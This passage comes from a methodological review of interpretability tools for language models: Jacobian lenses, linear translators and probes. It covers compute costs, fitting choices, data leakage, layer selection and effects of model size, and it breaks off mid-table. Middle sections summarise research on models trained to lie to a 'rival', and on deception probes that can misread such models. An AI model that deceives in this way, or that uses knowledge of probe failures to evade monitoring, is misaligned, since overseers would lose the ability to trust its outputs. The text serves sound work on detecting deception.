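Across the three random seeds for each pool, results had a standard deviation below 0.03 points. All three seeds used the same pool, so this spread doesn't capture the uncertainty from the data. Du and Ma compute their intervals by resampling whole test sequences, to account for the dependence between positions. The interval for the 0.85-point gain on the existing test is 0.81–0.89. It treats the fitted readouts as fixed, so it doesn't capture the effect of the choice of training sequences either. Measuring that effect would require refitting on other pools.

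A larger pool made much more difference for LangFlow, another diffusion model. Agreement was 62.6% with 1,024 short sequences and 74.2% with 8,192. The smaller pool did worse because it had too few examples of many tokens. With that pool, agreement was 99% on tokens that appeared at least 100 times in the fitting data, 27% on those that appeared 1–99 times, and zero on those that never appeared. The readout has to learn separate weights for each token, so it can't output a token absent from the fitting data. Here, the number of examples of each answer matters more than the total relative to d. Translators and J-lenses mostly avoid this problem by reusing the model's own unembedding, but a probe with many classes also has it.

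### What a Jacobian lens costs

The J-lens needs few prompts, but each one is expensive. A forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of parameters in the model's layers, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Carrying a gradient back to the hidden states takes about the same again. (Ordinary training also computes gradients for the parameters, which doubles the cost of the backward pass.) With the J-lens's d backward passes per prompt, n prompts of T tokens take roughly

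2 · N · T · d · n

operations. The single forward pass per prompt is negligible in comparison. The cost depends on the earliest layer of interest, because the gradient passes through all the later layers on its way there and yields their matrices as well.

A published version of this formula for GPT-2-medium wrongly describes N as an overhead constant of about 0.95. With 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens and a width of 1,024, that value would give about 250 million operations, but the same analysis reports a total of 8.2 × 10¹⁶. That total requires N to be about 313 million, close to the 302 million parameters in the model's layers. The 0.95 is probably the ratio of backward to forward compute, which had the same measured value.

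Since N usually grows with width, the cost rises steeply with model size:

| Model | Parameters in the layers | Width | Operations per 128-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.3 billion | 1,024 | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 billion | 4,096 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68 billion | 8,192 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The compute that pays for 1,000 prompts on the 8-billion-parameter model pays for about 50 on the 70-billion one. GPT-2-medium took 22 seconds per prompt on a single small GPU. Inkling took 526 seconds per prompt on eight H200s, running 64 output coordinates at a time in 96 batches. Each half of 125 prompts took 18.6 hours, so a 1,000-prompt lens would need about 1,200 GPU-hours. (Inkling routes each token through only some of its parameters, so the N in the formula is well below 950 billion.)

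This gives researchers a reason to use fewer prompts for larger models. Inkling's 250 is a quarter of Gurnee and colleagues' default, which by the square-root law would double the error if everything else were equal. But public fits on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 24 prompts to 1,000, so habit and purpose clearly matter too.

Fitting a translator takes much less computation than fitting a J-lens, even when the translator requires many more examples. At a width of 4,096, fitting a translator on 45,000 independent examples takes 45,000 forward passes if each prompt supplies one position, while fitting a J-lens on 100 prompts takes about 410,000 backward passes. But the number of examples required to keep the translator's excess error constant grows with width, so its computation also scales with parameters times width, though with a smaller constant factor.

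Random projections can reduce the number of backward passes needed to fit a J-lens. *jspace-lenses*, which provides lenses for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, uses a Hutchinson estimator. It draws a random vector v, computes vᵀJ in a single backward pass, and multiplies v by the result to get vvᵀJ. The full method needs one backward pass per output coordinate. If the coordinates of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of vvᵀ is the identity, so the average of vvᵀJ is J. The Llama lens uses 32 projections and 1,000 prompts, and the full method would take 128 times as many backward passes with the same prompts.

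The saving adds noise. With fresh random signs for every projection, the relative error of the matrix is at least √(d/(mn)) for m projections per prompt, or about 36% for the Llama lens. The noise affects any one token's score much less, because it spreads over 4,096 dimensions and the score depends on only one of them. The error in the cosine similarity between the token's unembedding row and the mapped state is about 1/√(mn), or 0.006. Two unrelated directions at this width typically have a similarity of 0.016, so the noise should rarely promote an irrelevant token to the top. *JLD*, which also uses random projections, found that two per image crop gave an overlap of 0.967 with its standard eight, and four gave 0.990. For a fixed number of backward passes, using many prompts with a few projections each is usually better, because every new prompt reduces both the projection noise and the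 error from variation between prompts.

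## Settings of the fit that change the reading

More prompts bring a fit closer to its target. The other settings determine the target, so two fits with unlimited data could still disagree because they read different positions or because their training labels mean different things. The settings below are in the order a researcher has to choose them.

### Position and prompt format

Ruscio and Thompson, who are unusually explicit about where they read, used the hidden state at the last prompt token. For each question, they tokenised the prompt, a space and the answer together, then took the first token after the prompt as the target, which gives the version of the token that would come next in the text. They took 2,000 records from PopQA, a collection of simple facts about subjects such as people, books and places, and used 1,500 to fit their readers and 500 to evaluate them.

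Their check that the answer starts there covers only correct responses, so some wrong ones may have begun with a filler word. What counts as wrong is also somewhat ambiguous, because PopQA accepts several names for many answers but the target is the first token of only one. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 24 of the 358 "failures" seem to have begun with another accepted name.

The prompt's format can change the hidden state. Ruscio and Thompson tried four layouts of the same question, such as "Q:" and "A:" instead of "Question:" and "Answer:". In each of the eight models, they found 18–45 cases where one layout produced the right answer and another didn't. They then copied the last-position state, taken three quarters of the way up the model, from the successful run into the same place in the failing one. This recovered the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the state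 came from a different question. The effect is large, though the samples are small. If two models are given different layouts, a difference in their readings may come from the layouts, even when the operators are perfect.

Chat templates insert marker tokens between the user's message and the answer. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that these markers take several tokens in Llama and fewer in Gemma. "Three tokens before the answer" is therefore a different kind of position in each model, so it is safer to define the position by its role in the template.

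### Three readers on the same failures

Ruscio and Thompson applied the logit lens, a ridge translator and a trained probe to the same wrong answers, using layers between 40% and 90% of each model's depth. They set the translator's penalty to 1% of the squared size of a coordinate, summed over the fitting records and averaged over coordinates. The penalty therefore grows with the number of records, which keeps the amount of shrinkage constant. It roughly halves the coefficient of a direction with a hundredth of the average variance.

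The probe is less standard. It maps the hidden state and a candidate token's input embedding to 128 numbers each and takes their dot product as the score. It is trained to score the right answer above answers to other questions of the same type. At a width of 4,096, it has about a million weights per layer but fewer than 1,500 training records, so it needs the random-label control.

The Qwen3 models make it possible to compare the readers across sizes within one family. The last four columns give the share of each model's failures in which the right token beat all of its decoys:

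| Qwen3 base model | Fully correct answers | Logit lens | Translator | Trained probe | Random-label probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.4% | 27.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% | 12.0% |
| 1.7B | 14.8% | 29.0% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 12.7% |
| 4B | 17.4% | 29.2% | 39.2% | 27.7% | 11.5% |
| 8B | 21.4% | 26.8% | 40.7% | 26.3% | 12.6% |
| 14B | 25.2% | 33.4% | 38.7% | 27.6% | 13.5% |

With eight decoys, a random guess is right one time in nine, or 11%, and the random-label results are close to that. The real readers score well above 11% at every size.

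Whether larger models have more readable failures depends on the method used to read them. The translator's share rises by 7 points from 0.6B to 8B, about twice the standard error of that difference. The probe's share is flat, and the logit lens's share doesn't clearly rise until 14B. The models also fail on different questions. Larger models answer more of the 500 correctly, and the ones they still miss are presumably harder. I would not infer a scaling trend from this table.

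The logit lens and the translator also give different results on individual questions. Across the eight main models, only 36–59% of the failures counted as readable by either method were counted as readable by both.

The trained probe may have a weakness because the fitting and evaluation sets share no records but can share answers. Some answers are common within a type of question, and the decoys are all distinct, so a probe could do slightly better by learning which answers are common. The random-label control wouldn't detect this, because training on random labels removes the link between being common and being correct. Fitting the same probe on the candidate tokens without the hidden states would show how much this matters.

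A readable answer also isn't necessarily close to being the output. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final state to give the right token as much support as the model's correct answers typically have. In the Qwen3 series, this put the right token first in 47% of failures at 0.6B and 85% at 14B. Every reader's share changed much less. Among failures that had missed by similar margins, the edit worked less often on readable ones than on unreadable ones in every model, although in several models the difference could be chance.

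### Normalising once

It may seem odd that normalising the final state twice distorted Ruscio and Thompson's earlier results, since rescaling a vector to a standard size a second time changes nothing. But the normalisation in these models also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight:

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h)

Here rms(h) is the root mean square of the coordinates of h, g holds the d learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Applying the formula twice gives g ⊙ g ⊙ h times a constant, which squares every weight. This would not change the ranking of tokens if all the weights were equal, but the distortion grows as the weights differ more, which probably explains why the damage varied so much from model to model.

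Among the eight main models, the problem was worst in Qwen2.5-3B, where the top token matched the model's own in only 16% of prompts. In the five Qwen3 models, it matched in 0–34% of prompts. The distorted scores in Qwen2.5-3B still had a correlation of 0.96 with the correct ones, so a looser check could easily have missed the problem.

The error also contributed to a false difference between models. The earlier version divided the models into two groups, according to whether raising the right answer's support could fix their mistakes. Qwen2.5-3B was in the group where this almost never worked. In the corrected version, raising the support fixes 91% of that model's failures, and Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn the division. They also changed the prompts and the set of failures, so the normalisation may not account for the whole reversal.

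A related setting for probes is whether to rescale each coordinate before fitting. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) standardise their inputs in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, while Jayabahu uses the raw states with C fixed at 1. On raw states, a coordinate that is ten times larger needs a weight only a tenth as large for the same effect, so it adds only a hundredth as much to the penalty. The same C can therefore regularise strongly at one layer and hardly at all at another layer or in another model.

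### Targets and averages in a Jacobian lens

Each part of the J-lens's definition has alternatives. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares five recipes on Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with means and with medians:

| Setting | Usual choice | Alternatives | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target layer | last but one for Sonnet 4.5 | final layer | the final layer sometimes adds noisy tokens |
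| Attention weights | free to respond | frozen | freezing can strengthen the effect of removing a concept |
| Combining Jacobians | mean | median | small advantage for the mean in recovering concepts |
| Positions | all | skip the first few, or those before punctuation | no meaningful improvement |

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the final layer adds noise because it mainly adjusts next-token probabilities and holds less of the meaning. Leaving it out departs slightly from the definition, but the unembedding still seems to work on the result.

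Freezing attention removes one of the two ways a change can spread. An attention module adds terms of the form a·v, where v is content from some position and a is the weight on it. A small change to the hidden state affects both:

change in a·v ≈ a·(change in v) + v·(change in a)

The frozen version keeps only the first term, so it measures what moves between positions while the choice of positions stays fixed. That choice depends heavily on context, so the second term may add mostly noise to an average over prompts. This explanation would fit the stronger removal effects, but Gurnee and colleagues don't test it.

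Taking the median of each entry across prompts limits the influence of a few huge Jacobians, but it discards effects that occur in a minority of prompts. If an entry is 0 in 60% of prompts and 1 in the rest, its mean is 0.4 and its median is 0. The median also depends on the coordinate system, so rotating the residual stream, taking the median and rotating back generally gives a different matrix. I'd use the mean and check whether the median changes the conclusion.

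The recipes performed similarly overall, which suggests that the J-lens on Sonnet 4.5 is not very sensitive to the choice of recipe. However, the tests average over many prompts, and no similar comparison shows whether smaller models are equally insensitive.

Yan and colleagues changed the average more drastically and saw a larger effect. They kept only the pairs of source and target positions with the largest Jacobians, measured by total squared size, and discarded the rest. For each prompt, they then counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appeared in the lens's top ten tokens. The table gives the average over six sets of prompts on Qwen3-8B:

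| Position pairs kept | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Top 50% | 18.6 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 |
| Only pairs with the same source and target | 17.1 |
| Only pairs with different source and target | 15.0 |

The gain is greatest for questions in other languages, where the count rises from 40.1 to 48.4 with the top 20%. There is no gain for multi-step factual questions. Yan and colleagues report results for only one model, without error bars, and they compare the cut-offs on the same prompts they use to report the gain. Like Gurnee and colleagues' recovery score, the count leaves out wrong concepts. Filtering looks promising, but the best cut-off for another model could be quite different.

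Filtering also changes what the lens estimates, from the average effect of a hidden state to the average effect where effects are large. Weak effects can contribute a lot to the unfiltered average if they all point the same way. For example, ninety responses of size 1 in the same direction add up to more than ten responses of size 3. If a researcher filters one model's lens but not another's, the two readings measure different quantities.

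A gentler adjustment is to add a multiple of the identity matrix, which pulls the J-lens towards the logit lens. Suppose the fitted matrix has a mean squared sampling error of V/n and the true J lies at a squared distance D² from the identity. If the adjusted matrix puts weight w on the identity and 1 − w on the fitted matrix, its expected squared error is

(1 − w)² V/n + w² D²

which is smallest at w = (V/n) / (V/n + D²). The identity therefore helps most when there are few prompts and J is close to it. In GPT-2-medium, the sampling error at layer 4 is about four times that at layer 20, so V/n is about 16 times as large. That favours a larger w at layer 4, but D² is probably larger there too, because more layers lie in between. The best weight could go either way, and a matrix with less error won't necessarily rank tokens better.

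How much of the identity to add also depends on how the code averages the Jacobians. Each Jacobian from a position to itself already contains one identity. Summing over target positions keeps that identity at full size, while averaging over all pairs of positions in a 128-token prompt divides it by 64.5. In the averaged case, adding one more identity would make it about 65 times as strong, which could outweigh the other terms. Any added identity also raises split-half agreement.

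### When the fitting labels have two meanings

Because a probe's label comes from the researcher, the choice of fitting examples can leave its meaning open. Jayabahu demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival:

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
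| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we fit a "truth probe" only on conversations with allies, where the model has no reason to lie. The truth and the required answer have the same label in every row, so fitting a probe to either one gives identical weights. We can't tell from the fitting data which one the probe will match when a rival asks. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

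With rivals, the two labels are opposites. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the two classes, so reversing every label turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. For any probe fitted on allies,

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1

on the rival conversations. A score far below chance for truth is the same result as a score far above chance for the required answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival conversations. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so they still encoded the truth, and the low AUROC alone did not show that training had hidden or removed it. The truth disagreed with the required answer in half of the second probe's fitting examples, so that probe could not succeed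 by reading the required answer.

The mixed probe was also fitted on twice as many examples, about 700 instead of 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare the probes on equal numbers. I doubt that sample size explains a move from 0.006 to 1.000, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of mixing. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. When an instructed version of Gemma had to work the bit out by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This late rise makes simple copying an unlikely explanation in that version of the game.

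Even with aliasing, an ally-fitted probe does not always follow the required answer. In two training runs of Llama-3.1-8B on the same game, with different step and batch sizes, the ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.056 and 0.815. In the second run, the model had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. The mixed probes scored 1.000 in both runs, so the bit was perfectly decodable in both models. Anyone looking only at the ally-fitted probes would wrongly conclude that the two models differ greatly in how well they represent the truth.

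The same ambiguity can appear when only the prompt changes. Jayabahu gave one Llama-3.1-8B model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Refitting an ally probe for each wording gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe, fitted on another wording, gave 0.875 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same rival conversations. Ordinary validation did not reveal this difference, because both probes classified held-out ally conversations perfectly.

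A fixed probe isn't always better than a refitted one. Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the stated-bit game to the version where the model must infer the bit. In the reward-trained Gemma, the score fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both scores within one model helps show whether the representation or the probe has changed.

### Where the 70.6% comes from

In support of this concern, Jayabahu cites a finding by Natarajan and colleagues, who trained probes to detect deception, that the prompts used for fitting explain 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. Their fitting examples present the same factual statement under two different system prompts, such as one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and one telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns which prompt the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of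 each statement so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true.

They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different settings and measured each one's AUC (the same quantity as AUROC) on a fixed set of examples. They then divided the variance among the settings, and repeated the analysis on a much larger model:

| Setting | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
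| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to include | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The 70.6% refers to variation in AUC between probes, not variation in a given probe's scores between examples. It doesn't mean that 70.6% of a reading is an artefact.

The shares also depend on the range of settings tried. The Gemma probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31, all from the middle of the model or later, and adding layer 2 would probably have raised the layer's share substantially. Some of the prompt pairs Natarajan and colleagues wrote differ greatly in meaning, from white lies to forgery. The two models agree closely, which is good evidence that the prompt contrast matters a lot for this kind of probe, but it doesn't show that the choice of layer hardly matters.

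The choice of contrasting prompts can decide whether a detector works. In one of their test sets, models lie under pressure about facts they know. The default honest-or-deceptive prompts gave an AUC of 0.374, worse than chance, while prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Jayabahu mentions the 0.374 as the kind of result that people may misread as missing information, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused it.

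### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

Held-out data reveals overfitting only if it differs enough from the fitting data that a probe can't score well by memorising. Suppose we write ten paraphrases of each of 100 questions, give each question a random yes-or-no label, and read hidden states of width 2,000. If we split the 1,000 prompts at random, nearly every test prompt has several paraphrases in the fitting set. A linear probe can learn to recognise each question and repeat its label, so it may score close to 100% even though the labels are random. If we instead hold out all the paraphrases of some questions, accuracy on those questions falls to 50%.

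To expose this problem, a control with shuffled labels has to give all versions of a question the same random label. Shuffling the labels prompt by prompt would give paraphrases of the same question conflicting labels. Memorising the question would then no longer help, so the control would score at chance while the real score stayed inflated.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, faced this problem when they looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, challenged each answer in four ways (such as "Are you sure?"), and recorded whether the model switched to a wrong answer. The four conversations about a question are identical up to the challenge, so their hidden states are near-duplicates, and they held out all four together.

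They read the state at the last prompt token before the second answer, and used the difference between the average state before switching and the average state before holding firm as a direction. In a Qwen pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, this direction had an AUROC of 0.814 on the data used to fit it and 0.53, about chance, on held-out questions. With the full data, Llama's score fell from 0.708 to 0.548. The same procedure detected whether a challenge was present in both models with an AUROC of 1.000, so the code can find a direction when a strong one exists.

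These drops are measured between the fitting data and new questions, so they combine the effect of near-duplicates with ordinary overfitting, which must be severe with 52 examples at a width of 1,536. Separating the two would also require the score from holding out single conversations while leaving others about the same question in the fitting set.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the leak was probably harmless. They studied small transformers, some of which pass the hidden state through the same block of layers several times. Each prompt contains the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, followed by five questions about which node is a given number of steps from a starting node. They used probes to look for the nodes in between.

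The first split divided the 25,000 questions at random, with 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. The chance that the other four questions in a test question's cycle also landed in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so almost every test question shared its cycle with a fitting example. A later split divided the questions by prompt instead, with 4,000 prompts for fitting and 1,000 for testing, so that no cycle appeared on both sides.

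Some of the published results still use the first split, but they don't seem badly inflated. Each probe has only about 4,000 weights, too few to memorise thousands of cycles. More directly, the same probes stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance on an untrained model, even though its states also carry information about the prompt. This is a useful test for leaks of this kind because any success on an untrained model must come from the input and the probe.

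The results still use a mix of splits, which matters for one comparison. In models that reuse their layers, the intermediate nodes become readable gradually. The key evidence that they become readable only near the end in an ordinary 32-layer model uses the stricter split. The evidence that extra training signals make the pattern gradual in the ordinary model too comes from the looser split, so it deserves a little more caution.

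### Choosing the layer by its test score

Most studies fit one operator per layer and then report the best layer. If the same data are used to choose the layer and to score it, the reported score will be too high even when every fit is sound. With 200 yes-or-no test examples, the accuracy of a useless probe varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The best of 32 independent useless probes would average about 57%, and the best of 80 about 59%. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still tends to favour the deeper model.

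Choosing the best layer affects the one borderline result in Aamir and Bin Adil's study. The best of their 28 Qwen layers scored 0.582 on held-out questions, just above the threshold of 0.574 from shuffled labels. The shuffled runs averaged 0.504 with a standard deviation of 0.035. An average so close to 0.5 suggests that they didn't pick the best layer separately for each shuffled run. If they had, and the layers were independent, the average would have been about 0.574. The 0.582 is therefore even weaker evidence of a usable direction than it looks, which supports their conclusion that they found none.

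Natarajan and colleagues show how much selection can matter, though they chose among prompt pairs rather than layers. Across ten test sets, the default probe had an average AUC of 0.689. One probe chosen on separate validation examples raised this to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each test set after seeing the results on that set gave 0.797. They present the last figure as a ceiling, and part of the gain is real, since different probes seem to work best for different kinds of deception. One jump, from 0.374 to 0.697, is too large to be luck. But where the best of 23 prompt pairs gains only a few points, much of the gain could be luck.

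Choosing a single layer can also hide the effect a study is looking for. In several of the models where Jayabahu's probes, fitted on ally conversations, failed on rival conversations at the final layer, probes fitted the same way scored 1.000 at earlier layers. Picking the best layer on the rival conversations would give a perfect truth detector, while always using the last layer would give one that is almost perfectly wrong. Validating on ally conversations may not settle the choice, since a probe can pass that test and still fail on rival conversations. Jayabahu recommends plotting every layer, which shows the reversal and where it begins.

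When a single number is needed, researchers usually choose the layer on validation data and score it once on the test set, as Gekhman and colleagues did. Ruscio and Thompson's comparison with decoys needs no extra data. It takes the best score over the same layers for the right answer and for each decoy, so the search favors neither. This works best when scores are comparable between layers. Their trained probe's scores aren't calibrated across layers, so a layer that happens to produce large scores could decide most of the comparisons.

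## Why model size changes what a fixed recipe measures

Suppose a researcher applies the same recipe to two models of different sizes, collecting the last-token states for 2,000 questions, fitting an operator at every layer, and reporting the best layer's score. The small model has 24 layers and a width of 896, and the large one has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Several things the recipe depends on change with the model.

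### What moves when the recipe stays fixed

The 2,000 questions provide 2.2 examples per dimension for the small model and 0.49 for the large one. This change has the most complicated consequences, which the next subsection covers.

Layer numbers also stop being comparable. Layer 12 has 12 layers above it in the small model and 20 in the large one. Choosing the halfway layer in each model narrows the gap to 12 against 16. For a translator or a J-lens, whose target is the final state, every extra layer adds nonlinear steps that one matrix has to approximate. If the two layers are instead matched by distance to the output, they sit at different fractions of their models' depth. A probe's target comes from outside the model, so its fit depends on how much of the computation has happened by that layer rather than on the distance to the output.

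Models in one family usually share a tokeniser, but comparisons across sizes often mix families. In Ruscio and Thompson's test, the right answer's first token must outscore those of up to eight decoys, which must have distinct first tokens. When a tokeniser splits names into shorter pieces, more answers share a first token, as "San Diego" and "San Francisco" often do. If that leaves only five decoys, a random guess succeeds one time in six instead of one in nine.

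Larger models get more questions right, so a study of failures covers different questions at each size. Suppose the small model fails on 440 of 500 questions and the large one fails on 370 of those 440. Suppose also that 30% of the 370 shared failures are readable in each model, as are 60% of the 70 easier questions that only the small model misses. The readable share is then 35% for the small model and 30% for the large one, even though the shared failures are equally readable in both. Restricting the comparison to the shared failures removes this difference, but the result then describes only the harder questions.

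Settings calibrated on a model's successes have the same problem. Ruscio and Thompson's edit of the final state uses the median support among the model's own successful answers, calculated from at most 57 answers in Qwen3-0.6B and 126 in Qwen3-14B.

Finally, searching for the best layer tends to favour deeper models because it has more layers to choose from, with 24 in the small model and 32 in the large one. Defining the search range as a fraction of depth doesn't remove this advantage, since 40–90% of the depth includes 14 layers of a 28-layer model and 21 of a 40-layer one.

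### Width pushes the score in both directions

A wider state makes it easier for a linear probe to fit noise. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, quantified this exactly. His setup has n points in d dimensions, each with a random yes-or-no label. The points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. C(n, d) is the number of labellings that some hyperplane through the origin can separate.

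Now add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, and such hyperplanes have one dimension fewer to vary in. So

C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

Solving this and dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labellings gives a probability that is easy to picture: it equals the chance that n − 1 fair coin tosses produce at most d − 1 heads. If n is at most d, that always happens, so a probe can separate any labels at all. If n = 2d, it happens exactly half the time. (An offset in the probe counts as one extra dimension.)

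With 2,000 examples at a width of 4,096, a probe can therefore always fit random labels perfectly. At a width of 896, the probability of a perfect fit is about two in a million. This is the probability of getting at most 896 heads in 1,999 tosses of a fair coin, where 896 is 4.6 standard deviations below the average.

Failing to separate the labels perfectly doesn't mean that the narrow probe fits no noise. A simple model shows how much it fits, and also how width can hide a real signal. Let each hidden state be a fixed vector of length s, with a plus sign for "yes" and a minus sign for "no", plus independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. The probe's direction is the average "yes" state minus the average "no" state. To a close approximation, its accuracy is

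on new data: Φ( s² / √(s² + d/n) )

on the fitting data: Φ( √(s² + d/n) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. For 2,000 examples this gives:

| Signal s | Best possible | Fitting data, d = 896 | New data, d = 896 | Fitting data, d = 4,096 | New data, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 80% | 62% | 94% | 57% |
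| 1 | 84% | 89% | 80% | 96% | 72% |

The signal is equally strong in both models, but the wide model scores higher on the fitting data in every row and lower on new data in every row that contains a signal. Anything that lets fitting data into the test, such as near-duplicate questions, therefore favours the wide model. With 200 test questions, the wide model's 57% is only two standard deviations above chance, so a researcher could easily report that the larger model has no readable signal.

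In this model, accuracy on new data depends on d and n only through their ratio, so giving the wide model 9,143 examples would make its accuracy equal to the narrow model's. This is the usual argument for matching examples per dimension. It depends on the noise being equally large in all directions, which is not true of real hidden states.

### A probe for errors that confidence misses

Carmichael (2026), in *Architectural Observability Collapse in Transformers*, compared linear probes across 25 models and found that the amount of fitting data could decide whether a signal appeared at all. The probes look for errors that a model's own confidence doesn't reveal. For each model and layer, the procedure is:

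1. At each token of a set of Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103), record the model's loss on the actual next token, its highest next-token probability, and the length of the hidden state.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the other two quantities. Label the token 1 if its loss is higher than predicted and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a linear probe on the hidden states to predict this label, using 20 passes over the data.
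4. On other text, convert the probe's scores, the losses and the two controls to ranks. Remove whatever the controls predict linearly from the scores and the losses, and correlate what is left.

The result is a partial correlation, which Carmichael calls observability. Values up to 0.15 count as near the detection floor, because random, shuffled and underpowered probes mostly score in or near that range. Healthy models in the main controlled comparison score 0.21 or higher.

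In the smallest GPT-2, the probe's correlation with the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after controlling for confidence and length, and across 14 models the controls removed 60% of the raw correlation on average. Error probes without such a control are probably measuring confidence to a large extent. But these two controls don't account for all the information in the output. Adding a control for the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how spread out it is, cut the score from 0.282 to 0.196 in GPT-2 and from 0.240 to 0.103 in Qwen2.5-7B. The size of the gap between two models therefore depends on which controls the researcher includes.

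A stricter version also controls for a small neural network that predicts the loss from the final layer's state. Across the four GPT-2 sizes, the ordinary score barely changed (0.279–0.290), but the score with this stricter control rose from 0.099 to 0.174. Carmichael concludes that larger models carry more information about their errors that the output layer discards.

The network had 64 hidden units at every model size, so it may have been too small for the wider models. Carmichael checked this by scaling the number of hidden units with model width, and the surviving part in the largest GPT-2 rose to 0.211. This is surprising because a larger network can represent everything a smaller one can, so it should remove at least as much. The larger network probably fitted less well because it had too little data or training. Poor fitting could also explain some of the apparent growth with model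 size, although networks of 64 to 512 units gave nearly identical results in Qwen2.5-7B.

### The models where the signal collapses

The Pythia models share their training text and tokeniser, which makes them the best-controlled part of the study. Carmichael's default is 350 token positions per dimension, and the fourth column converts this to tokens:

| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Tokens at the default | Partial correlation |
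|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 179,200 | 0.301 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 268,800 | 0.382 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 358,400 | 0.105 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 716,800 | 0.246 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 716,800 | 0.106 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 896,000 | 0.208 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 1,433,600 | 0.240 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 1,792,000 | 0.238 |

The two low scores came from the only models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. A second 1.4B model, trained on a deduplicated version of the text, scored 0.100. No layer of these models did much better, and nonlinear probes raised the scores only to 0.139 (410M) and 0.172 (1.4B). Carmichael concludes that the architecture determines whether training preserves the signal.

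The comparison between 1B and 1.4B is the most convincing, because the models have the same width and so got the same number of tokens and probe updates. Early in training both scored about 0.3. The 1.4B model then fell to 0.113, recovered to 0.214 at step 64,000, and ended at 0.106. That recovery weakens the claim that architecture cleanly divides the models into two groups, since one model moved across nearly the whole gap between the groups during training. The reported p-value of 0.036 is 1/28, the chance that a pair of models named in advance would show the largest gap among the 28 possible pairs. It overstates the evidence if the pair's shared architecture stood out only after the results were in.

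In other families, the pattern follows the family more than the size:

| Model | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.215 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.275 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.255 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.286 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.091 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.093 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.313 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, so architecture alone can't explain the difference between them. Carmichael attributes it to how training interacts with architecture. The model families also use different tokenisers, which changes what counts as one prediction and therefore the losses the probe has to explain.

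The practical gap is smaller than the gap in these numbers. Carmichael flagged the 10% of tokens that each probe scored as most likely to be errors, and counted the errors among them that confidence had missed. These made up 9.8% of all errors in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.7% in the supposedly collapsed Llama-3.1-8B.

For each model, Carmichael chose the best layer with one random seed and reported the average of seven other seeds at that layer. This doesn't remove the advantage of searching many layers, because a seed changes the probe's starting weights and not the data. But the bias seems small here. The three best layers were within 0.015 of each other in all but one model, and scores on a separate test set differed by 5% on average.

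### The budget sweep on Qwen2.5-0.5B

Carmichael also refitted the probe for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has a width of 896, with seven different amounts of data:

| Examples per dimension | Tokens | Partial correlation |
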